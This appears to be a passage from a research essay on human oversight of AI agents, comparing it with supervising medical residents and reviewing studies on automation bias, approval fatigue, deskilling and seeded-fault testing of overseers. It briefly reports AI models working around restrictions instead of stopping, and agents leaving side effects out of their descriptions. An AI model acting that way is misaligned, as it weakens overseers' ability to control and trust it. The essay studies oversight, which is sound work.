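Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still needs evaluation at several hospitals, and that good scores on such tests wouldn't guarantee better results for patients. The framework also has a gap when used for approvals, because its tiers depend on a clinician's role and skill with AI, not on the risk of the agent's action or the medical knowledge needed to judge it. A nurse and a heart surgeon could both complete the first tier, even though they should not approve the same actions.

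### Where the comparison holds

An attending can judge a resident only by what the resident says and does. *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a summary of the paper by Abdulnour and colleagues, describes a similar problem with AI, whose users have to act on judgements they can't trace. In both cases, it makes sense to start with close supervision, collect evidence from real work and relax the supervision gradually.

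It also makes sense to give AI agents permission for a particular task in a particular place, as hospitals do with residents. Bergman argues that the risk of clinical AI arises where people use it, so reviewing the model alone is not enough.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to asking for help. Supervisors trust residents partly because residents call when they are unsure. Legion's AI must hand a patient over to a human clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks. This list covers only the dangers that somebody foresaw. A good resident may also call because something seems odd, even if they can't name the problem. Whether an AI does the same has to be tested separately, particularly since Anthropic's models have sometimes worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

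A resident is also personally accountable for careless work and can lose the right to practise. An AI can lose its licence too, but a company or a clinician bears the legal consequences. Mello says the courts have not yet settled who is liable for an AI's errors, mostly because few such claims have reached them.

### When the AI outperforms its overseer

An attending physician usually knows more than the resident, and has been a resident, so they recognise many of the mistakes residents make. Someone who oversees an AI may lack one or both of these advantages.

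Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. In a study published in Science in October 2026, the system and human doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, while generalist doctors with reference materials were right 36 per cent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

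The comparison has limits. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to real patients. Park (2026), for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that specialists or teams usually handle cases like the 304 in the hard set, whereas the doctors in the study were generalists. Even so, many hospitals and clinics would have to rely on generalists as overseers. The gap may also grow, because much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, according to Syzov (2026) for the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

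If one of these generalists oversaw the AI on the hard cases and insisted on their own diagnosis whenever the two differed, the final diagnosis would be right only 36 per cent of the time. If the doctor always accepted the AI's diagnosis, the final diagnosis would be right 83 per cent of the time, but the doctor's oversight would add nothing.

To improve on the AI, the doctor has to distinguish its 17 wrong diagnoses in every 100 from its 83 right ones. A doctor who rejected half the wrong ones and a fifth of the right ones would stop eight or nine mistakes but also reject about 17 correct diagnoses. This could still be worthwhile if a rejection meant only another blood test and a wrong diagnosis meant an unnecessary operation, but the review could do more harm than good if a rejection delayed urgent treatment.

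An AI that is better at diagnosis than the doctor overseeing it may still lack information that the doctor has. The doctor may know that a patient can't afford a drug or has stopped taking it. The shop's agent may write better code than any of the engineers without knowing that the accountant still uses the "orders_old" database. In both cases, the overseer adds more by checking the AI's proposal against what they know about the patient or the business than by redoing the AI's work.

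### New versions, speed and repeated errors

A resident remains the same person after earning permission, but the company behind an AI agent can replace the model overnight. The old version's record may then be a poor guide to the new one. Even if the new version makes fewer mistakes, it may make different ones, so overseers who knew the old version's weak points may look in the wrong places. Renewing a licence every year or two is too slow to keep up with these changes, so any important update should prompt a fresh assessment.

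Cao and colleagues recommend that hospitals set minimum scores for a new version of an agent, run it first in the background, where its output doesn't affect patients, and keep a way to return to the old version. In their fictional example, an agent that summarises patients' records falls below 95 per cent accuracy after the hospital changes its template for notes, and the director in charge restores the previous version. This might not work, because the previous version would face the same new template. Their alternative, switching the agent off and having staff write the summaries, would be safer if the staff still know how. Cao and colleagues therefore suggest that staff practise working without the AI.

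An agent's speed also makes it harder to supervise. A resident sees few enough patients in a day for an attending to discuss most of them, but an agent can make more decisions than anyone can read, so overseers have to rely on samples. Suppose Doctronic's AI issued 1,000 renewals in a month during the third phase and ten were faulty. Doctors would review 50 to 100 renewals, and the chance that they would see none of the faulty ones would be about 35 to 60 per cent. If the ten had something in common, such as the same drug, reviewers could find them more reliably by sampling each drug separately.

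Copies of an AI also tend to repeat the same error. If one resident misremembers a safe dose, the mistake affects that resident's patients, and colleagues who learned the dose correctly may notice it. If a model has the dose wrong, the mistake may recur in every clinic that uses the model. Asking a second copy to check the first would offer little protection. A hundred good decisions about similar patients are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the same flaw could remain hidden in all of them.

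However, shared errors are easier to correct once somebody finds them. A developer can correct a model everywhere at once, while a hospital can't retrain all its residents that quickly. Utah removed a drug from Doctronic's list for every patient in a single decision. The agreement also requires the system to log each decision, so reviewers who find one faulty renewal can search for others like it.

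### When checking is easier than doing

An overseer may not need to be as capable as the AI, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. A chess beginner can confirm that a move gives checkmate without being able to find it. Likewise, a doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may be able to order the test that confirms it. If checking were always easier, it would matter much less that an AI outperforms the person who approves its actions.

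The comparison with a trainee doctor holds when the overseer can reliably test the AI's answer without depending on the AI's account of it. Doctronic's reviewers can compare a proposed dose with the patient's last prescription. At the shop, an engineer can test the correction on a copy of the payment service and count how many database connections stay open. Both checks are quick, and neither requires the overseer to repeat the AI's reasoning.

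An action is harder to check when it must avoid harmful side effects as well as achieve its purpose. The trial run would show that the correction closes the connections, but it would reveal the missing receipts only if somebody thought to look for them. To be confident that there are no such side effects, the overseer needs a good idea of what could go wrong, which may take almost as much knowledge as writing the correction. A beginner at chess has a similar difficulty judging a grandmaster's quiet move, because its purpose becomes clear only ten moves later.

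Overseers also need enough time to check the agent's actions. If a check takes five minutes and the agent proposes an action every ten seconds, one overseer can check only one action in 30, however easy each check is. The shop could slow the agent down, automate the simple checks or require approval for fewer actions. Checking is also harder when results appear late. A doctor can't quickly test whether a drug will prevent a stroke in ten years, so they need enough medical knowledge to judge the reasoning and evidence behind the prescription.

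## Whether expertise makes someone a better overseer of AI

Judging an agent's action can take a lot of knowledge, but it is not obvious which kind helps most. One kind is expertise in the subject. For example, the engineer who wrote the online shop's payment service knows how it handles database connections. Another is knowledge of how the AI fails, such as knowing that this agent describes its changes accurately but leaves out their side effects. A third is skill in checking, which means thinking of what could be wrong with a proposal and finding evidence that would expose the fault. Someone can have one of these without the others, and their job title doesn't show which ones they have.

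Two rates measure how well a person checks an AI agent's proposals. The catch rate is the share of bad proposals they refuse, and the false refusal rate is the share of good proposals they refuse. A person who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate, so the catch rate means little without the false refusal rate. Few experiments report both.

### Radiologists who see wrong suggestions

Radiology is convenient for studying automation bias because researchers can show doctors an image with a known diagnosis and attach a wrong suggestion to it. Dratsch and colleagues did this in a 2023 experiment, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) considers the clearest estimate of automation bias in doctors. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to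 trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with AI and once without, and on some scans the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm.

| | Least experienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
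|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated correctly, correct suggestion | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | 63.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Same scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding | 23.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

In both experiments, the three groups did about equally well until the AI made a mistake. The least experienced readers of the brain scans were far more likely to give up a correct judgement when the AI contradicted it, but a hospital that tested the readers only without AI would have seen almost no difference between them.

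Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The effect may be smaller in a clinic, since the suggestions were simulated, errors were much more frequent than in real systems, and no patient depended on the answers. The result for brain scans is more encouraging, but each group contributed only 30 readings of scans with false findings.

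An AI can also mislead overseers by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. In cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 39 per cent with AI and 71 per cent without it. At the shop, an overseer might likewise examine a deployment less carefully if the approval request lists no risks.

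In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 conditions from chest X-rays, sometimes with predictions from a real AI system and sometimes without. The AI made some radiologists more accurate and others less accurate, but years of experience, a specialism in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit. Radiologists' estimates improved when the AI's predictions were accurate and got worse when they were inaccurate.

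A radiologist's skill without AI also did not reliably predict how much AI helped. The weaker radiologists appeared to gain most when Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same X-rays, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers measured skill on one set of X-rays and benefit on another. Using the same X-rays can be misleading because a radiologist who does badly on some of them through bad luck will probably do better on a second reading, with or without AI.

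This is consistent with the experiments with wrong suggestions, because Yu and colleagues measured the combined effect of right and wrong predictions. A weaker radiologist might gain more from good advice and lose more from bad advice, so that the two roughly cancel out. The choice of radiologist still matters, because if AI changes everyone's accuracy by a similar amount on average, those who were better without it will still be better with it. A hospital choosing an overseer should care about how accurate each radiologist is with AI rather than how much each one improves.

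Later reviews mostly find some advantage for senior doctors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* found that junior doctors who used AI were less accurate than senior ones, but the difference was statistically significant only after adjustment for the type of scan.

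### Programmers who check an agent's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran an experiment closer to the shop's situation. They gave 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent that wrote the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the automatic checks fail in two others, and had a silent defect in the remaining two, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

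In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. The example supplied with the task would not necessarily have exposed this, nor would a test with a cancelled charge. But a participant who entered a £20 charge and a £20 refund would have expected a balance of zero and seen £20.

Participants who rated themselves as beginners in Python, the programming language of the tasks, fixed 16.7 per cent of the silent defects. Intermediate programmers fixed 39.1 per cent and advanced programmers 57.1 per cent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, who fixed about 2 of 12 defects and 8 of 14 respectively. The difference is in the same direction as in the radiology experiments, but even the advanced programmers did not fix nearly half of the defects.

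Whether a defect was fixed depended at least as much on the defect as on the programmer. Participants fixed 75 per cent of the defects in the refund task but only 8 per cent in another task, a difference the researchers had not noticed in their pilot. A single catch rate for an engineer could therefore mislead, because it depends heavily on which faults the engineer faced. The experiment also measured only how often people fixed defects, not how often they rejected correct code.

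Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic used an AI model to rate each user's expertise in the task at hand, which might be accounting or law rather than programming, and to judge whether the session succeeded. Among novices, 15 per cent of sessions had a success that could be verified from the session record, such as passing tests, compared with 28 to 33 per cent among users of intermediate expertise or above.

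Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject may be nearly as useful as mastery. The user's occupation mattered less. People in software jobs had verified success in about 30 per cent of sessions, and everyone else in about 26 per cent. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they know exactly which rules a program must follow and spot the month-end case it gets wrong.

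However, the link between expertise and success is partly built into the ratings. The model rated users' expertise by what they asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected it, and users who do these things well are likely to end up with working code. Success also doesn't always mean that the user caught errors, since the agent may have made none.

Subject knowledge may be most useful for errors that the AI is poorly equipped to find. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a person who ran X-ray experiments with a team of AI agents. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. Across three experiments, the person caught between 8 and 18 per cent of the errors that were corrected. These figures leave out any errors that the whole team missed, and the number of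 those is unknown.

### Where checking breaks down

Most participants in Dissanayake's experiment tried to check the code. The researchers traced 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect.

- In 65 attempts, participants did more than run the required checks.
- In 40, they examined a risk connected with the task's requirements.
- In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect.
- In 30, they recognised what the evidence meant.
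- In 26, they then fixed the defect, and in two further attempts they fixed it by another route.

The biggest drop comes early. In 23 attempts, participants only reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work without telling it what to look for. An observer would have seen them testing, but these tests could not reveal the fault. In another five attempts, participants got the right evidence but misread it.

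Four participants caught a defect but failed to repair it. An overseer who only has to approve or refuse an action doesn't need to repair anything, so the catch rate for that role was about 45 per cent, slightly higher than the 39 per cent of defects that participants fixed.

Confidence was a poor guide to success. When participants missed a defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of cases. Time spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they did not, although part of the extra time must have gone on the repair itself. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found a similar problem among people who checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made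 them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

People can also notice a fault and do nothing about it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed the output of an AI system that grades videos of teaching, after researchers had planted errors in it. The experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and with 10 per cent of the correct outputs. But they changed their own ratings only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (21 per cent) than when it was right (17 per cent). An overseer's doubts about a deployment at the shop offer no protection if the overseer approves it anyway.

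*EduPanel* is unusual in reporting both rates, so they can be used to estimate how well an expert would oversee an agent. Suppose 5 of every 100 actions the agent proposes are bad, and the overseer refuses every action they disagree with. An overseer with the experts' rates would refuse about two of the bad actions and allow the other three, while also refusing nine or ten good ones. Most of the refusals would be mistakes, and colleagues might soon stop taking them seriously.

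Checking seems to improve with feedback. Halfway through their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three solutions. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They recognised more of the defects, although they did not check more often. Practice and suspicion may each explain some of this, since one participant said the results suggested "a trap in the questions". People overseeing real agents rarely get such prompt feedback, because a silent defect may go unnoticed for months.

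### Familiarity with AI

So far, the evidence is against assuming that people who use AI every day know its weaknesses. In Dissanayake's experiment, participants who often delegated work to agents were no better at fixing silent defects than those who rarely did. Yu and colleagues likewise found that previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI.

General training in AI may not be enough either. Sánchez reports a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half of them received suggestions from a language model, with serious errors added in three of six cases, and reasoned less accurately than the doctors whose suggestions had no added errors. The course did not fully protect them from the errors, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every doctor had taken it.

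Some of the problem may be a general tendency to defer to advice, which learning about AI would not cure. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

These studies measured how much people had used AI or learned about it in general, which is different from knowing the faults of a particular system. An engineer who has read the reports on the agent's last 20 bad deployments may know that it tends to overlook refunds, while another who has used it daily for a year may have approved that mistake several times without finding out. Such knowledge would probably help an overseer choose the right test, but none of these experiments measured it separately.

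Years of experience are an unreliable measure of any of the three kinds of expertise. In radiology, they partly indicate subject knowledge and resistance to wrong suggestions, though many experienced readers still follow the AI when it is wrong. They are a poor guide to how well a person knows a new AI system, because nobody can have used it for long. It is unclear whether they indicate skill in checking. Advanced programmers may have done better in Dissanayake's experiment because they thought of better tests, understood the code, or both.

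### How new and experienced users supervise a coding agent

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial tasks. Records from deployed agents can show what people do in their own work, but they rarely show whether the agent was right.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code up to early 2026. By default, Claude Code asked users to approve each action, but they could switch to full automatic approval. New users did so in about 20 per cent of sessions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026), this figure passed 40 per cent once users had completed roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work between one user message and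 the next), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, experienced users have learned which moments need their attention.

Complacency would also lead to more automatic approval. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI before their experiment, and one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another would not use the AI's output directly when a task was important, which sounds more like good judgement, though the same person may be complacent on some days and careful on others.

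There is a simpler explanation than Anthropic's for the rise in interruptions. A user who is asked to approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, whereas a user with automatic approval can stop it only by interrupting. If each turn contains five approval requests and the user refuses 3 per cent of requests, the user will refuse at least one action in about 14 per cent of turns. These refusals disappear if the user switches to automatic approval. A rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 per cent of turns would make up for less than a third of them, so the user would intervene less overall.

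Users may also interrupt because they changed their minds, not because the agent made a mistake. Those who reach 750 sessions are not a random sample of those who started, since people who distrusted the agent may have quit early. To separate skill from complacency, researchers would have to know which of the agent's actions were bad and how many of those each group stopped.

Data from outside Anthropic suggest that most corrections come late. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, Claude Code users interrupted the agent after 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of prompts, depending on how much of the coding they left to it. About 46 per cent of the time, they objected or asked for corrections after it had finished. These users were evidently paying attention to the results, but objecting afterwards doesn't reverse an action such as deleting a database.

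People also seem to be less involved in the tasks that are hardest to judge. Anthropic examined individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87 per cent of the actions in the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 per cent in the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this may be because approving each step becomes impractical in long tasks, and because complex tasks may come from more experienced users. Most of the actions carried little risk and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, but the company relied on its own model for these estimates.

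### Fatigue and the number of requests

An overseer's competence may decline over the course of a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the coding agent in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

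The testers refused the command in 13.6 per cent of cases. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The commands were meant to be obvious, so it seems likely that most testers knew enough to recognise them but had stopped reading.

Anthropic used the experiment to justify replacing most approval requests with auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks dangerous ones. The check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several of the company's paid plans since August 2026, so the earlier figures on automatic approval predate this change. A user who lets the agent run today may have an automated check reviewing its actions, which most such users lacked a year ago.

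Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. The company doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, or whether experienced programmers did better than others. It also doesn't say whether the number of requests each tester saw before the dangerous one was random. If it wasn't, testers with long sessions may have differed from the rest in other ways. Even so, the fall from 17 to 5 per cent is large enough to take seriously, and both figures are low.

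Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 per cent of ordinary permission requests. Like a low rejection rate in Kang's scheme, this doesn't show whether they read the requests. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, so they evidently do consider plans, perhaps because plans are rarer or because they contain choices users have opinions about.

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison has the same weakness as the surgical records, because users chose the mode and may have chosen it to suit the task. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. For the shop, this would mean keeping human approval for deletions and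 changes to the payment code.

Attention can also fade after very few tasks. In Dissanayake's experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive, but it fits the common experience of being careful for a while after something has gone wrong.

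### Loss of skill through reliance on AI

Over months, overseers may also lose the subject expertise that made them useful. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies the doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction with those they did without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

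HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* reports that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower after adjustment for other factors. Budzyń's team told The Hospitalist that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the team had expected experienced doctors to be less affected.

The doctors may have become used to waiting for the AI to point things out, but the study can't establish this. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, noted in comments published by Science Media Centre España (2025) that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may simply have been busier and more tired. Only 648 of the later colonoscopies were done without AI, and those patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

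Budzyń's team also told The Hospitalist that detection rates fell more in centres that had started with higher rates, which they took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable. But a centre with an unusually high rate in one period tends to have a lower one in the next by chance alone. The same effect at first distorted the analysis of radiologists' skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in all. The main measure was the share in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

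| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group was clearly better or worse than at the start. The inexperienced doctors' adjusted odds of finding a polyp were almost exactly the same as before, so they seem not to have learned much from the AI.

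The Norwegian trial makes a loss as large as Poland's less likely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). In the Polish study, it was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89). An 11 to 24 per cent fall in the odds would therefore fit both intervals, although the studies counted different kinds of growth.

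The trials also differed in ways that could matter. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to show whether any one of them had changed.

Both colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors do the work themselves. An overseer has to judge an agent's work, and that ability could fade faster or more slowly than the ability to do the work. One AI user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues felt their programming skills "getting rusty" because AI now wrote all their code. If the shop's engineers stop writing payment code, they may be less likely to notice a missing receipt in the agent's version, but they will also see many more examples of the agent's work. Neither study can show which effect would be stronger.

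## Testing whether an overseer is competent

Job title, years of experience and confidence are poor guides to how well someone checks an agent's work, so the online shop needs better evidence before it lets an engineer approve changes to the payment service. It could ask the engineer's supervisor for a rating, give the engineer an exam or study how the engineer handles requests at work. Hospitals collect all three kinds of evidence about doctors, and researchers have tested how useful each is.

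### What a supervisor's rating measures

Ratings take little extra work, because supervisors already see the person at work. Basehore, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance*, analysed 4,217 forms about 353 medical students. On each form, a supervisor rated skills such as examining a patient and chose how closely someone should supervise the student with the next patient.

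Students with better skill ratings were trusted with more independence. Averaged over all placements, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.70 to 0.77, depending on the skill (1 would mean perfect agreement). It was weaker within some placements, such as obstetrics and gynaecology (0.39 to 0.51).

However, the same supervisor gave both ratings on the same form. A student who made a good general impression would probably get high marks for both, whether or not they examined patients well. The study therefore shows that a supervisor's two ratings are fairly consistent with each other, but not that they are accurate. A manager at the shop could likewise call an engineer a careful reviewer, and recommend them for approving deployments, without ever seeing them catch a fault.

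### How many ratings make a reliable decision

A measurement is reliable if repeating it would give much the same result. In *Use of entrustable professional activities for reliable overall entrustment decisions*, Schumacher, Sklansky and Rissmiller (2026) calculated how many EPAs a committee must assess to decide reliably whether a resident is ready for practice overall. They used 166,077 ratings across 17 EPAs, which committees at 48 American paediatric training programmes had given to 4,250 residents.

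They measured reliability with a generalizability coefficient. Suppose a committee averages each resident's ratings over several EPAs. Some residents will have higher averages because they are better doctors overall, and others because the committee happened to assess the EPAs they are good at. The coefficient is the share of the variation between averages that comes from lasting differences between residents. In its simplest form, it is

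coefficient = V / (V + E/k),

where V is the variance between residents, E is the variance of the noise in a single rating and k is the number of EPAs. The noise shrinks as k grows, because lucky and unlucky ratings cancel out.

Six EPAs gave a coefficient of 0.8 and 12 gave 0.9. At graduation, committees needed 9 to 13 EPAs to reach 0.9, meaning 90 per cent of the variation reflected differences between residents. By the simple formula, a single EPA would give about 0.4, so more than half of the variation would be noise.

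A high coefficient doesn't prove that the ratings are correct. If a committee likes a resident and rates them highly on everything, the formula counts that favour as a real difference between residents. The coefficient also applies only to an overall decision. Twelve good ratings may show that an engineer is a capable reviewer in general, but the shop would still need separate evidence of how well they judge database deletions.

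### Readiness varies by task

An overall decision about competence can hide large differences between activities. An earlier study, *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities* (Schumacher, West and colleagues, 2020), collected committees' ratings of 1,987 residents at 23 paediatric training programmes. The share of graduating residents whom committees judged ready to work unsupervised ranged from 53 to 98 per cent, depending on the EPA.

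| Activity | Graduates judged ready |
|---|---|
| Caring for a healthy newborn | 98% |
| Managing common acute illnesses | 93% |
| Resuscitating and stabilising a patient | 77% |
| Providing consultation to other professionals | 69% |
| Managing behavioural and mental health problems | 53% |

For 9 of the 17 EPAs, committees considered fewer than 90 per cent of graduates ready, even though all these residents were about to finish the same training.

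The figures are committees' opinions, and nobody tested them against how the graduates later performed. Each programme rated only about six of the EPAs, so some of the variation may come from differences between programmes. Committees could decline to rate a resident they felt unable to assess, and did so in 14 per cent of reports. The shop's managers should have the same option so that they don't have to guess.

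### Fairness between groups

Ratings can also be unfair. *Assessment of Pediatric Residents in the United States* (Kakara Anderson, West and colleagues, 2026) compared committees' ratings of 475 residents at 15 programmes by sex and ethnicity. The groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they reached the middle levels of supervision, but Asian residents took longer to reach the highest level than the comparison group of Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander residents.

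At graduation, Asian men also had lower ratings for leading a team, and women in the comparison category had lower ratings for handing patients over to colleagues. Kakara Anderson and colleagues call the disparities subtle and the results for combinations of sex and ethnicity exploratory. The study included at most 28 Asian men, and the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made, so one or two differences could be due to chance. The model also estimated some average scores above the top of the rating scale, which makes the exact size of the gaps doubtful.

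Kakara Anderson and colleagues draw on earlier research to attribute the gaps to inequity in assessment rather than differences in performance. They can't test this with their own data, because the ratings were their only measure of performance. The shop could check its ratings by giving all its overseers the same faults to find. If two engineers caught the same number but their manager consistently rated one lower, the shop would have reason to question the rating.

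### Examinations and what happens to patients

*Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared how well doctors' milestone ratings and national certification exam scores predicted their patients' outcomes. Milestone ratings describe a resident's progress in broad competencies. The study followed 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating patients in hospital, through 455,120 hospital stays of older Americans.

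Patients of doctors with high milestone ratings had a seven-day death rate 2.7 per cent higher than patients of doctors with low ratings, but the interval ran from 5.2 per cent lower to 10.6 per cent higher, so the difference could easily be chance. Exam scores showed a clearer difference. The death rate was 8.0 per cent lower among patients of doctors in the top quarter of scores than among patients of those in the bottom quarter, with an interval from 3.1 to 13.0 per cent. Since 3.5 per cent of all patients died within seven days, that is about three fewer deaths per 1,000 hospital stays.

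The researchers adjusted for patients' characteristics and for differences between hospitals, but they can't show that the knowledge tested in the exam saved lives. Doctors with high scores may also have been more careful or had better training. The result also doesn't show that making doctors study harder for the exam would reduce deaths. The study compares the averages of two large groups, so it can't establish whether an individual doctor is safe, and it doesn't support any particular pass mark.

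The result for ratings has limits too. The interval includes a modest benefit, and everyone in the study had completed training, so we can't tell whether ratings help identify residents who should not finish. Milestone ratings also differ from entrustment decisions about particular activities. Finally, the study looked at doctors treating patients themselves, which is different from judging somebody else's proposal.

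Still, everyone who takes the exam answers questions with known answers, and their marks don't depend on who supervises them. The shop could get the same advantage by showing engineers 40 past proposals, some of them faulty, and asking whether they would approve each one and why. This would test judgement more directly than questions about databases. But engineers would know they were being tested and would have time to concentrate, so a good result would show what they can do at their best.

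### The limits of an ordinary work record

An engineer's record of real approvals avoids that problem, but the shop seldom knows how many of the proposals were bad. Suppose an engineer has approved 200 actions without an incident. If 1 per cent of the agent's proposals are bad, there is a 13 per cent chance that all 200 were good, in which case someone who approved everything without reading it would have the same record. Some of the 200 actions may also have caused damage that nobody has noticed yet.

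Watching the engineer work helps only if the observer can tell useful checks from tests that could not expose the fault. Such tests were common in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. To measure what share of bad proposals the overseer catches, the shop has to know which proposals are bad and still observe the overseer under ordinary conditions.

### Faults placed on purpose

A seeded fault meets both requirements. It is a known bad action placed among real approval requests to see whether the overseer catches it. For instance, the shop could insert a request to deploy a change that would stop the shop from sending receipts to customers. The harness would record the overseer's decision and block the change even if the overseer approved it.

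Airports have long tested their X-ray screeners, who almost never see a real bomb, with software called threat image projection. It adds stored images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-ray images of passengers' bags, usually for 1 to 4 per cent of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). Screeners press a button when they suspect a prohibited item, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, they examine the bag again with the projection removed.

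The European Union requires extra training for screeners who detect too few projected threat images. The US Transportation Security Administration uses the results to evaluate individual officers and adapt their training, according to its page *Threat Image Projection*.

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with those of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners who detected more projections also did better in the covert tests. A screener whose detection rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 per cent higher odds of passing a covert test.

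This is good evidence that seeded faults measure a real ability. But screeners found only 79 per cent of the items in the covert tests, a smaller share than they detected of the projections. One likely reason is that some projections look artificial. An overseer at the shop could also recognise a seeded request, for example if its explanation were written in a different style from the agent's. A score on seeded faults may therefore be better for comparing overseers than for estimating how many real faults each will catch.

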